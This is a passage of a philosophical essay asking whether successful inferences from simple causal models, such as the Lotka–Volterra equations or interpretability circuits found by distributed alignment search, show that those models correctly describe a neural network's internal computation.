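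Gabriele Contessa's account is based on how users interpret a model. In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (2007), he compares the map of the London Underground with its logo. Both denote the network, but only the map helps anyone travel from Holborn to Finsbury Park. Contessa attributes this difference to users interpreting the map in terms of the network. They take the circles and tabs to denote stations and the colored lines to denote train services. Usually, an interpretation pairs every relevant object, relation and function in the model with exactly one in the target.

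These pairings give the user rules of inference. A colored line joins Holborn to Bethnal Green, so the user may infer that direct trains run between them. No line joins Holborn to Highbury & Islington, so the user may infer that there is no direct train. Contessa calls an inference valid if it follows the rules, and sound if its conclusion is also true. A user of a 1930s map can validly infer that no direct train runs from Euston to Oxford Circus, but the inference is no longer sound because the Victoria line now connects them. A model represents its target completely faithfully if all the valid inferences are sound, and partially faithfully if some are.

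Many models don't have the properties that their users attribute to the target. The DEKI account, which Nguyen and Frigg defend in their 2022 book *Scientific Representation*, handles this with a key. The name stands for denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. The model denotes the target and exemplifies some properties, meaning that it has them and its context of use makes them stand out. The key converts these properties into others, and the user imputes at least one of those to the target. For example, if two churches are 4 centimeters apart on a 1:50,000 map, the key converts this into 2 kilometers. The user then imputes that distance to the actual churches, and the imputation is false if the map is inaccurate.

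### Justified inference on one model

Contessa derives the inferences from an interpretation, whereas Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord start with the inferences and ask how scientists justify them. In *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto* (2022), they argue that a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified surrogative consequences that answer questions about the target. A surrogative consequence is the conclusion of an inference from the model to the target. It is justified if and only if scientists have secured five entitlements: relevance, characterization, measurement, derivation and no defeaters. A scientific community secures these through published work, peer review and debate, so an individual's confidence isn't enough.

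Khalifa and colleagues illustrate them with the Lotka–Volterra equations:

- dx/dt = αx − βxy
- dy/dt = δxy − γy.

Until x and y are interpreted as numbers of animals, the equations are pure mathematics. They describe two quantities that can rise and fall in turn. A rise in x leads to a rise in y, which leads to a fall in x and then a fall in y.

Relevance requires that the conclusions answer the questions guiding the inquiry. Suppose ecologists want to know whether predation alone could make two populations rise and fall. The term αx makes prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, which is false of every species. Such an idealization is harmless if it doesn't distort the answer or prevent one. It may be harmless here, but it would prevent an answer if the ecologists wanted to know how many hares a forest can feed.

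Characterization requires an appropriate interpretation of the model's elements. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently interpreted x as the number of prey, y as the number of predators, α as the prey's growth rate, βxy as the rate of predation, δxy as the growth of the predator population, and γ as the rate at which predators die or leave. An interpretation needs scientific support, and ecologists argued about whether αx was a plausible description of population growth. The same equations also model certain chemical reactions, and when they are interpreted that way, no conclusions about animals follow from them.

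Measurement requires reliable values for the variables and constants. The Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts bought and sold show a ten-year cycle in nineteenth-century Canada. To apply the equations to Canadian lynx and hares, researchers had to estimate the constants and population sizes from these records, and they disagreed for decades about how to do it.

Derivation requires that the result follow from the model, once scientists have interpreted it and supplied any values it needs. To find a steady state in which both species are present, we set both rates of change to zero, which gives y = α/β predators and x = γ/δ prey. With the invented values α = 0.6, β = 0.02, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001 per year, there are 30 predators and 500 prey. Each year the prey would gain 300 animals and lose 300 to predators, while the predators would gain 15 and lose 15.

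The last entitlement is that there be no defeaters, which are facts outside the model that refute the conclusion or undercut the model's support for it. Evidence that the lynx lived mainly on other prey would undercut the inference to a steady state, though a steady state might still exist. The Canadian records challenged the model more directly, because its curves didn't match the populations, and in some analyses the hare data fitted the predator equation better than the prey equation.

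It is slightly unclear when measurement is necessary. Khalifa and colleagues describe all five entitlements as necessary, but they also accept that one can justifiably conclude, without measuring anything, that some steady state exists. The sensible reading is that measurement is necessary only when the answer depends on particular values.

On this account, someone who calls the equations a representation of the lynx and hares endorses a set of inferences. The word "true" works similarly. Someone who says "everything Hannah says is true" endorses all of Hannah's statements, including future ones, without repeating them. A poor representation supports few undefeated conclusions that matter to the inquiry, and a model that supports none does not represent the target. Two models can represent the same target by supporting different conclusions, as when ecologists add a limit on the prey population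 to the equations.

### Deflationary and substantive accounts

According to a substantive account, something makes a model represent its target and explains why people can reason from one to the other. Candidates include similarity, isomorphism, Contessa's interpretations and the conditions of DEKI. According to a deflationary account, no such thing exists. The label comes from theories of truth, where deflationists hold that once we accept that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, truth has no deeper nature left to analyze. In *Deflationary Representation, Inference, and Practice*, Suárez treats representation the same way, starting from platitudes about how people use the concept.

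Contessa finds two ideas in Suárez's position. One is that representation has no features deeper than force and inferential capacity. The other is that each case of representation does have some deeper feature, but the feature varies, so that one model relies on similarity and another on isomorphism. The second idea allows an explanation of how each particular model works, but not a single explanation for all models.

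Khalifa and colleagues give sufficient conditions, which Suárez refuses to do, and they explain how scientists justify their inferences. They still call their view deflationary, because none of the five entitlements is a relation between model and target such as similarity. Critics suspect that the view relies on such a relation anyway, since interpreting x as the number of hares looks a lot like making x denote the hares. Khalifa and colleagues reply that characterization only attaches a description in ordinary language to a symbol, and that every account of scientific models assumes that words refer to things. This reply is fair if scientific models pose a problem separate from that of language. Callender and Cohen deny that they do, so it won't persuade them.

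### Whether anything can represent anything

If use determines representational force, people can in principle use anything to represent anything. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, accepts this and gives the example of using a salt shaker, a pepper mill and a mug to represent the positions of three Lithuanian cities. Critics usually object that such a permissive account misses what is special about models.

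Inferential capacity does set a limit, however. Three objects on a table support specific inferences about the relative positions of three cities, but a lone salt shaker supports none about Madagascar. Contessa considers a harder case, in which someone reinterprets Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom so that the electron stands for a hockey puck and the nucleus for the surface of a frozen pond. Under this interpretation, it is valid to infer that the puck has a negative charge and circles the ice. These conclusions are absurd, but Contessa accepts that the model represents the puck, though entirely unfaithfully. A sincere scientific hypothesis could also turn out to be wrong in every respect, and we would still say that it was about its target, but unlike the puck model, it was worth investigating.

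Khalifa and colleagues' account excludes the puck because no inquiry into pucks would justify that characterization. Contessa's more permissive view causes few problems as long as nobody treats "represents" as praise. Under his view, showing that a model represents something is no evidence that the model is right.

### Whether inferentialism confuses representing with representing accurately

Suárez argues that a model can support correct inferences and still mislead its users, because an inference can be correct even if its conclusion is false. This answers the objection that defining representation in terms of inference makes every representation a good one. For example, a photograph of Suárez waving a Union Jack in a crowd at the Queen's parade might lead a competent viewer to conclude that he is British. The viewer would have reasoned correctly, although Suárez isn't British. He defines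 truth separately, so that a representation is true only if it licenses no inferences to false conclusions. Contessa also separates representation from truth, by distinguishing valid inferences from sound ones.

The objection is more serious for Khalifa and colleagues, because evidence can remove the justification for an inference. Thomson's model of the atom, for example, spread the positive charge evenly through a sphere with electrons embedded in it. In 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold foil, and about one in 20,000 were deflected by an average of 90 degrees. Thomson's model implied that the deflections would be very small, so the experiment defeated that inference. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the model would have stopped representing the atom if later experiments had defeated every other relevant inference. Contessa's view that it would still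 represent the atom, but unfaithfully, is more natural here.

Khalifa and colleagues say that there is no sharp line between a bad representation and no representation, and that a bad one may still have some use. Thomson's model can therefore count as a representation, since it correctly implies that atoms contain electrons, but a model that is wrong about everything cannot. Their five entitlements are more convincing as an account of when scientists may rely on a model's conclusions than of what makes the model represent its target.

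### Why the inferences succeed

Contessa objects that Suárez leaves our ability to reason with models unexplained, as mysterious as soothsaying. Hudson raises a related objection using the Lotka–Volterra equations. The numbers of predators and prey in the Adriatic Sea might fit the equations by coincidence. Suárez allows that such a correlation could be spurious, but Hudson argues that this concedes too much, because if a real explanation differs from a coincidental fit, something in the world must correspond to the model beyond the inferences that people draw from it.

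Suárez can reply that each model's success has its own explanation, which may involve similarity in one case and isomorphism in another. Khalifa and colleagues can point to the five entitlements, but these explain why an ecologist may draw a conclusion, not why the conclusion turns out to be true, which was the point of the objection.

Contessa's own account doesn't answer this either. An interpretation explains why it is valid to infer from an ideal pendulum that the tension in a swing's rope is greatest at the lowest point. He concedes that it doesn't explain why the conclusion should be true of the swing, and he calls for a separate account of faithful representation. DEKI has the same gap, because a user can apply the key properly and still impute a property that the target lacks. The objection therefore shows that accuracy needs its own explanation, but it doesn't favor substantive accounts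 of what makes a model about its target.

Pesonen, who defends inferentialism, holds that a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial inferences in practice unless it captured something important about the target, such as its causal structure, although this is not a logical requirement. This leaves open how far correct inferences justify conclusions about causal structure, and a claim about a network's algorithm depends on the answer.

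### The argument from neural modelling

Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, argues that neuroscience counts against Suárez's account, which treats structural likeness as optional for representation. In the visual cortex, the arrangement of neurons matches the arrangement of light on the retina. Grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, fire in a regular hexagonal pattern as an animal moves about. Astobiza cites recordings by Vollan and colleagues in which animals couldn't navigate accurately when the stable relations between groups of grid cells briefly broke down, even though their decision-making circuits were intact. If the brain can't represent space without this correspondence, Suárez's account can't explain how the brain represents.

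Suárez's account is about models that scientists build, which Astobiza calls imposed representations, as opposed to the brain's own, or intrinsic, representations. Astobiza grants that Suárez does not fail on his own terms, but still tests the account against intrinsic representations for two reasons. First, Suárez's book describes force and inferential capacity as the most general necessary conditions available for cognitive representation. Second, scientists need brains to use their models, so imposed representations depend on intrinsic ones. The first reason is a fair complaint about scope. The second proves little, since a traveler's visual cortex may need structural correspondence to see a map, but it doesn't follow that the map needs it to represent the city.

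Pesonen draws the opposite lesson and extends inferentialism to the mind. People can't stipulate the targets of their own mental models, because stipulating already requires mental representation. He proposes that goal-directed interaction with the environment determines those targets instead.

Astobiza's other argument is about scientific models themselves. A treatment for the effects of a stroke has to act on particular circuits, cells or receptors, and no drug acts on an "inferential capacity". A doctor can't use a model that predicts the symptoms but omits the mechanism to decide what to treat. This is a strong reason to demand causal accuracy when the aim is to intervene, but inferentialists can accept it as a requirement on good models. In the terms of Khalifa and colleagues, a model is relevant to the question of what a drug would do only if it can be used to answer that question.

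Astobiza's leading example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse from the early 1950s. Its equations describe how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane, a property called conductance. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know the molecular structure of the channels that let the ions through. Astobiza counts the model as mechanistic because it captures the causes at one level and leaves lower-level causes unspecified. The model supports inferences about the effects of changing the membrane's conductance, but it can't by itself predict the effect of altering a particular part of a channel.

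## The argument from correct inference to a correct description

Suppose that a researcher uses the three-gate circuit to predict how a trained network will respond to thousands of interventions, and that every prediction comes true. It is tempting to conclude that the circuit correctly describes what the network computes inside. An inferentialist could defend that conclusion like this:

1. A model represents its target for users who can draw inferences about the target by the norms of a competent practice.
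2. Interpretability research has such norms.
3. The inferences that researchers draw from the high-level model about the network come out right.
4. Therefore, researchers may say that the high-level model correctly describes the network's internal computation.

Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument in print, so this is a reconstruction from views that people hold. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, come close. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and they would judge a proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But this replaces the question of whether a description is correct with how useful it is, and the argument above is about correctness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,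 do argue from successful prediction to a correct description, but they are realists who think the network has a mechanism of its own for the description to match.

Premise 1 goes further than Suárez, who offers only necessary conditions for representation. It is closer to the view of Khalifa and colleagues, if the norms are strict enough to secure the five entitlements in that view. Even then, it establishes only that the circuit represents the network. A model can represent its target inaccurately, so the case for accuracy depends on premise 3.

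That premise is ambiguous. If "the inferences" means those researchers have tested, researchers can know that the premise is true, but the conclusion also covers untested interventions and inputs. If it means all the inferences that the practice permits, the conclusion nearly follows, since Contessa calls a model completely faithful when every valid inference from it is sound, but researchers can verify the premise only for toy networks. Premise 3 also has to include inferences about what happens when someone changes the intermediate steps, since the rival circuit gets every binary answer right too.

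### The five entitlements in interpretability

According to Khalifa and colleagues, surrogative inferences have the form "the model says that P, therefore C", where C is about the target. P and C are sometimes the same, as when a forecaster's model predicts that a hurricane will reach New Orleans and the forecaster concludes that it will. In interpretability they differ. For example, P might be that setting B₁ to 0 changes the circuit's answer to "yes", and C that overwriting a certain part of the network with the value it takes for an unequal pair changes the network's answer to "yes". The alignment map turns P into C by specifying the part and the value.

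Khalifa and colleagues developed their account for sciences such as ecology, but each entitlement has a counterpart here.

| Entitlement | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Chooses the question and sets a tolerance for error | Asks whether the network compares each pair before comparing the results |
| Characterization | Fixes an alignment map | Matches B₁ and B₂ with parts of a rotated hidden layer |
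| Measurement | Runs the network and performs interventions | Copies a value from the source run into the base run and records the answer |
| Derivation | Runs the algorithm | Works out that C becomes 1 when B₁ is set to 0 |
| No defeaters | Looks for failed predictions and other explanations | Checks whether another circuit fits the same results |

Tolerance belongs under relevance because the acceptable amount of error depends on the question. A circuit that correctly predicts the results of 97 percent of interventions may be good enough for learning how a network usually solves a task, but it can't support a guarantee that the network never does anything else.

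Interventions on a neural network do more than measurements do in the lynx and hare example. Ecologists could not set the number of lynx in nineteenth-century Canada and watch what happened to the hares. Interpretability researchers can make the change that the high-level model describes, so one experiment both supplies a value and tests the conclusion. If the circuit predicts "yes" and the network answers "no", they have found a defeater. But once they have performed an intervention, they know its result without the high-level model. They need the model for cases they have not tried, and in those cases they have to rely on the other entitlements.

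Defeaters can also be hard to recognize, because the network may be making a mistake. Suppose the part matched with B₂ takes its value for "same" when the network receives two faces with different expressions. Either the circuit is the wrong description, or the network follows the circuit and misrepresents this pair. Geiger and colleagues allow for the second possibility, since they think B₂'s causal role in the circuit determines what it stands for. They add that this interpretation depends on showing that the circuit is an apt abstraction of the network. Without that condition, a researcher could blame every failed prediction on the network.

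### When the network is the target

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, applies the same five entitlements to neural networks and reaches a negative result. He considers scientists who train a generic network, a standard design with few assumptions about the subject, and use its predictions to learn about something like the weather. He grants them three of the entitlements. They secure relevance by choosing how to process the data and design the network, and they secure measurement by choosing the samples and input variables. The network's calculation counts as derivation.

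Generic networks lack characterization. Each parameter in a linear statistical model has a meaning, such as how much the prediction changes when one feature of the target changes, but nobody can say what a particular weight in a deep network with tens of millions of them stands for in the weather. The scientists read off a prediction and believe it. Kieval concludes that if all five entitlements are necessary, generic networks can't support warranted surrogative inferences. Suárez's account could be stretched to include them, but Kieval worries that surrogative inference would become trivial if it covered any use of one thing to reach conclusions about another.

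He also does not think that probes and activation patching supply what is missing. These methods can show that a network uses information about some feature of the weather, which explains the network but need not give anyone a model for reasoning about the weather.

Kieval's objection concerns networks used as models. In a causal-abstraction claim, the network is the target, and researchers reason from a simple algorithm whose variables have stated meanings. For example, B₁ stands for whether the first pair matches, and the alignment map specifies where in the network B₁ is found. The claim therefore includes the characterization that Kieval finds missing. Interpretability methods explain only the network, but this is not a drawback here because the claim is about the network.

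A characterization still needs a justification. Interpretability researchers often search for an alignment map under which the interventions succeed, which makes that success poor evidence that they chose the right map. Kieval argues that scientists can characterize a target indirectly by building background knowledge into a network's design. For example, AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, requires its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as real distances do. Interpretability researchers could partly remedy their problem in a similar way, by restricting the alignment map in advance for reasons that don't depend on how the interventions turn out.

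Alignment maps also bear on a dispute about inferentialism. Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, argues that Khalifa and colleagues can't avoid relying on denotation. Their defense is that characterization only attaches words to symbols. This is hard to maintain for an alignment map, which links B₁ directly to particular activations, so Sartori's objection is especially convincing here. It doesn't damage premise 1, because Contessa's account, which openly accepts denotation, also explains representation by what users can infer.

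The change of target makes it easy to claim too much. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes model-directed interpretation, which aims to explain how a network reaches its outputs, from world-directed interpretation, which aims to learn about the network's subject matter. He describes how researchers slip from the first to the second. In one example, scientists trained a network to predict the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms. They saw that its first layer grouped the chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers responded to interactions between elements. They concluded that such networks can learn "essential domain knowledge". Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to show, that the layers represent such things at all.

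In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat a mechanism found inside a network as a source of hypotheses about the world, which then need independent tests. For example, if a network does run the equality circuit, that may suggest an experiment on how children solve the task, but it is not evidence that children solve it the same way.

### Whether interpretability research has the norms

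Premise 2 is about the practice of a whole field, and some researchers in that field doubt the premise. According to Hu and colleagues, interpretability still lacks a general logic for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. They propose five principles drawn from the history of neuroscience, one of which is to distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions downstream, so its effect doesn't reliably show what the silenced region does. Language models pose a similar problem. When researchers remove some of a model's attention heads, which move information between words, later components can partly compensate.

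Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation a part is supposed to perform, then predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. Much of this is already part of causal abstraction. For example, the equality circuit specifies an operation for every variable and implies that changing B₁ does not change B₂.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, start from another gap, the lack of a theory of which claims about internal computation a finite experiment can establish and what resources that requires. They predicted the resource requirements in advance for an audit of 223 claims about circuits in language models, and about nine in ten fell within the predicted range. Results like this suggest that the missing norms can be developed, but don't show that researchers already follow them.

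In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined what researchers write in their papers. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data, and economists are expected to state them. Lin and Liu list two for causal abstraction. The correspondence between network and high-level model must hold under intervention, and the search for an alignment map must find a genuine alignment instead of a statistical artifact. High interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't guarantee the second, because a search can find spurious alignments that score well. Lin and Liu call it "validation metric substitution" when a paper offers such a score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions.

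Their first audit covered ten papers, which they selected by hand from work on circuits, sparse autoencoders (a method for splitting activations into simpler features), causal abstraction and probing. A single coder searched the main texts as well as the abstracts, and recorded four things about each paper:

- **Type of claim.** Two abstracts made an explicit causal claim without saying what identified it, and the other eight made one implicitly.
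- **Assumptions.** No paper had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state any.
- **Falsifiability.** No paper had a test that could have falsified its assumptions, though three had a partial analysis of how sensitive the results were.
- **Substitution.** Five papers substituted a validation score for an assumption and three did so in part. The two that kept them apart were both critiques of existing methods.

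One of the ten was the paper in which Geiger, Wu and colleagues reported finding the equality circuit in a trained network. The coder classed its claim as explicitly causal with no stated basis for identification, and rated it "partial" on the other three counts.

In the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a paper with a section on identification assumptions. They often disagreed about substitution, so Lin and Liu report 19 cases if every disagreement is settled in favor of less substitution and 26 if it is settled in favor of more. The coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions. When another coder went through the same papers, agreement with the stricter labels was lower, at 0.25 and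 0.08 respectively.

The rules and the reading material clearly affected the results. All three causal-abstraction papers in the second audit were classified as substituting a score, while the two in the first audit were rated "partial". Abstracts have little room for caveats, which may explain the difference.

The finding of no dedicated sections in 30 papers is weak evidence, because people who read only abstracts could hardly have found a section in the main text. Lin and Liu nevertheless consider the finding robust. The absence of such sections in the first ten papers is better evidence, but Lin and Liu say that this sample is too small and selective to show how common the problem is.

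A field can also have norms that its papers don't spell out. On Khalifa and colleagues' account, a scientific community secures its entitlements partly through debate, and interpretability researchers do correct one another. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit they had found in the language model GPT-2 with activation patching. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can change a network's behavior in the expected way even when the behavior doesn't normally depend on the patched direction. Lin and Liu reply that such corrections come late because nobody stated the assumption. Their complaint is fair, because interpretability has fairly clear norms for running an algorithm and performing interventions, but weaker ones for justifying a characterization and ruling out defeaters. Premise 2 is therefore only partly true.

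Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm. A paper's abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy for identifying it. The main text should list the assumptions and give the reasons and evidence for each. For every core assumption, the paper should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is violated, or a description of what would count against it. It should also discuss how its conclusions would change if the assumption failed. In the equality example, the researchers would have to defend the assumption that their rotation is not an artifact of the search, and say what they would conclude if another rotation supported a different circuit equally well. The norm would make it easier to see whether a claim is justified, but a paper could follow it fully and still rest on a weak assumption.

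### Whether correct inferences are enough

Even if researchers met all these norms and their inferences came out right, a realist would ask whether the network contains what the high-level model describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations to be ontic, meaning that they refer to real things. For example, the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen, gives a chain of causes, but it is a bad explanation because there is no aether.

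Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that, over some range of inputs, the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the network's own.

Taken literally, this definition is too strict for causal abstraction. The equality circuit is an exact abstraction of the small network built by hand for the task, but it implies nothing about the network's second hidden layer and doesn't determine whether an unequal pair produces (1, 0) or (0, 1) in the first hidden layer. A more reasonable definition would require a match only for the variables in the explanation, at the level of detail the explanation uses.

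The definition is also too weak, because an explanation can imply the correct activations but misdescribe their causes. Someone might falsely explain the contrast circuit by saying that D₂ compares D₁ (the result for the first pair) with the result for the second pair, when in fact nothing depends on D₁. This explanation implies the correct values of D₁ and D₂ on every input, and only an intervention on D₁ would expose the mistake. Elsewhere in their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do require an explanation to be faithful to the network's causal structure at each stage.

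Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument from success to truth adapts the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which Hilary Putnam made famous. That argument holds that if our best scientific theories were not at least roughly true, the accuracy of their new predictions would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. First, a network that predicts new data well has probably captured real structure in the world, so its internal workings contain an explanation for researchers to find. Second, suppose a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that these activations represent something. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that explanation did not roughly match the network's own.

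The second step is a realist version of the argument from correct inference, and it is plausible when false explanations rarely succeed. A broad search can make false explanations succeed often. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers try 1,000 candidate explanations, of which 10 are correct. All 10 pass the test, but so do 5 percent of the 990 incorrect ones, or about 50. Only about one in six of the successful explanations is then correct. The reliability of a successful explanation therefore depends on how many others the researchers tried and how easily a wrong one could have passed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests used in practice may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

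Other researchers reach similar conclusions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement that algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a realist may believe in a true algorithm, but points out that the realist then needs evidence to single it out.

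Realists can accept that a network has more than one correct description, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a unique underlying explanation. Williams and colleagues compare networks to living things, where a biologist can describe a neuron as firing or describe the ion channels that make it fire. Both descriptions can be accurate. Realists can still hold that, once we have chosen a level of description, there is a fact about whether the causal relations we describe exist.

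An inferentialist can reply that requiring a match adds nothing to the researcher's evidence. Khalifa and colleagues argue that once ecologists have justified an inference from the Lotka–Volterra equations, they gain no further justification by adding that the term βxy is similar to the relationship between predators and prey. In a neural network, evidence of a mismatch would be an unexpected activation or an unexpected response to an intervention. Either would be a failed inference from the high-level model, so an inferentialist could also object to the model.

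This is a good reply about evidence, but it makes whether a description is correct depend on which inferences we count. If only inferences about the effects of changing B₁ and B₂ count, the equality circuit correctly describes the contrast circuit under a permissive alignment map. An inferentialist can reject that description without appealing to a special relation of matching, because the contrast circuit never combines the results for the two pairs. But this requires counting inferences about how the system gets from one step to the next. Interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't test those inferences, because it checks only the final output.

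## Which mappings between network and model are allowed

Interchange interventions test an algorithm only relative to a chosen alignment map. If researchers may choose any map, every algorithm for a task can pass the test. Philosophers faced an early form of this problem when they debated whether rocks and walls run computer programs.

### Rocks, walls and programs

Putnam and Searle objected to the simple account of computation, which requires only a mapping from physical states to program states that makes the transitions match. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states. If we map the first and third to A and the second and fourth to B, the rock counts as having run four steps of the program. A similar mapping works for other programs. Searle complained that, by the same standard, the wall behind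 him was running the word processor WordStar.

These mappings cover only what actually happened, not what the rock would have done in a different state, whereas a program has a rule for every state. Chalmers replies that the parts must match as well. He uses a model of computation called a combinatorial state automaton, whose state has several components, like the cells on a Turing machine's tape. To run one, a system needs a part for each component, and the parts must influence one another as the program's rules require, even for combinations of values that never come up. The rock fails because changing one of its parts would not produce the right next state.

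Causal abstraction, which is defined in terms of cells and interventions, requires the parts of a network to match the parts of a model. This requirement doesn't settle which ways of dividing the network into parts are acceptable. Single units in a trained network rarely correspond to the variables of an algorithm, so researchers divide a layer along other axes, of which there are a great many.

### Learning a rotation

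The usual way to find an alignment map is distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It learns a rotation of one layer by gradient descent, a procedure that reduces an error through many small adjustments. Researchers choose the layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to match with each high-level variable. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, the search then repeats four steps:

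1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Compare the network's answer with the high-level model's answer after the same interchange intervention.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the high-level model's answer becomes more probable.

The search for a mapping keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only the description of the network. But the high-level model supplies the target answers, so the search directly maximizes the agreement that researchers later report as evidence.

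For the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues compared three high-level models. One computes both equalities, one computes only the equality of the first pair, and one merely copies the first object and leaves all the work to the last step. With 16 units in each layer and eight coordinates for each variable, interchange-intervention accuracy was as follows:

| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
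|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First object copied | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The answer is "yes" or "no", so guessing scores about 50 percent. Without a rotation, a search through groups of units in the first layer reached only 60 percent for the model with both equalities. The grouping of units closest to the learned rotation reached 73 percent. The scores for rotations are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used in the search.

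The 90 percent in the table also shows that a good rotation can exist even when the score is low. A rotation that works perfectly for both equalities must also work for the first one alone, so the search evidently missed it.

Geiger and colleagues then checked whether the coordinates for the first equality only stored the two objects. They searched those coordinates for the identity of the first object and scored 51 percent, so the network seems to encode the equality itself. The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A high-level model with a variable for the relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal", scored 100 percent, but the matching coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT was storing the two words there, although the perfect score suggested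 that it had already computed their relation.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Nothing in the definition of abstraction under translation requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every invertible map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm for its task, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one. Written texts do, since each is a finite string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary.
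2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough. It has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and each layer has a unit to spare.
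5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some language models can never produce certain words in their vocabulary, but this seems rare.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. The inputs are countable, so each layer can reach only countably many states. A single coordinate can take any real value, and the real numbers are uncountable, so the map can give each state its own value on every new coordinate. The coordinate for B₁ then identifies the whole input and therefore determines B₁.

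An interchange intervention combines coordinates from different states. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 0), the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), and we copy only the B₁ coordinate from the source into the base. No input produces this combination, but it identifies both of the inputs it came from. In the equality circuit, B₁ is now 0 because the source's first pair differs, B₂ is 0 because the base's second pair differs, and the answer is "yes". The map can convert the combination into any unused activations that make the network answer "yes". Unused activations are always available because a small enough change to the activations leaves the answer the same, so each answer has uncountably many of them.

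A map like this works as a lookup table. The researcher has to run the algorithm for every combination of inputs to build the table, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer. The contrast circuit also required the researcher to calculate the last step of the equality algorithm in order to intervene on it.

Matching part by part doesn't prevent this, since each variable has its own coordinate and every interchange intervention has the predicted effect. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. The theorem is an idealization, because computers store activations with limited precision. It also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can find it.

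### Maps that succeed on untrained networks

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can transform activations nonlinearly but always lets the originals be recovered. They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, training each map on 1.28 million interventions and testing it on 10,000 others.

Accuracy again fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, but it was close to perfect in all three layers with reversible networks. The rotation results had seemed to show where the network represents the two equalities, but the results with reversible networks don't distinguish between the layers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where a network represents each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction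 is supposed to specify the location by assigning cells to each variable, but the assignment is not very informative if cells from any layer work.

Sutter and colleagues also tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex maps reached more than 80 percent in the best of five runs. In another task, the answer is "yes" if the second of three pairs matches and at least one of the others does too. Two different algorithms for this task scored almost perfectly on a trained network.

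The flexible maps' accuracy stayed near 50 percent for the algorithm that copies the first object, although the network seems to keep enough information for a perfect map. Sutter and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the limited capacity of their reversible networks.

Sutter and colleagues' second set of experiments used indirect object identification. A language model reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, followed by the words "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. They tested this algorithm on language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

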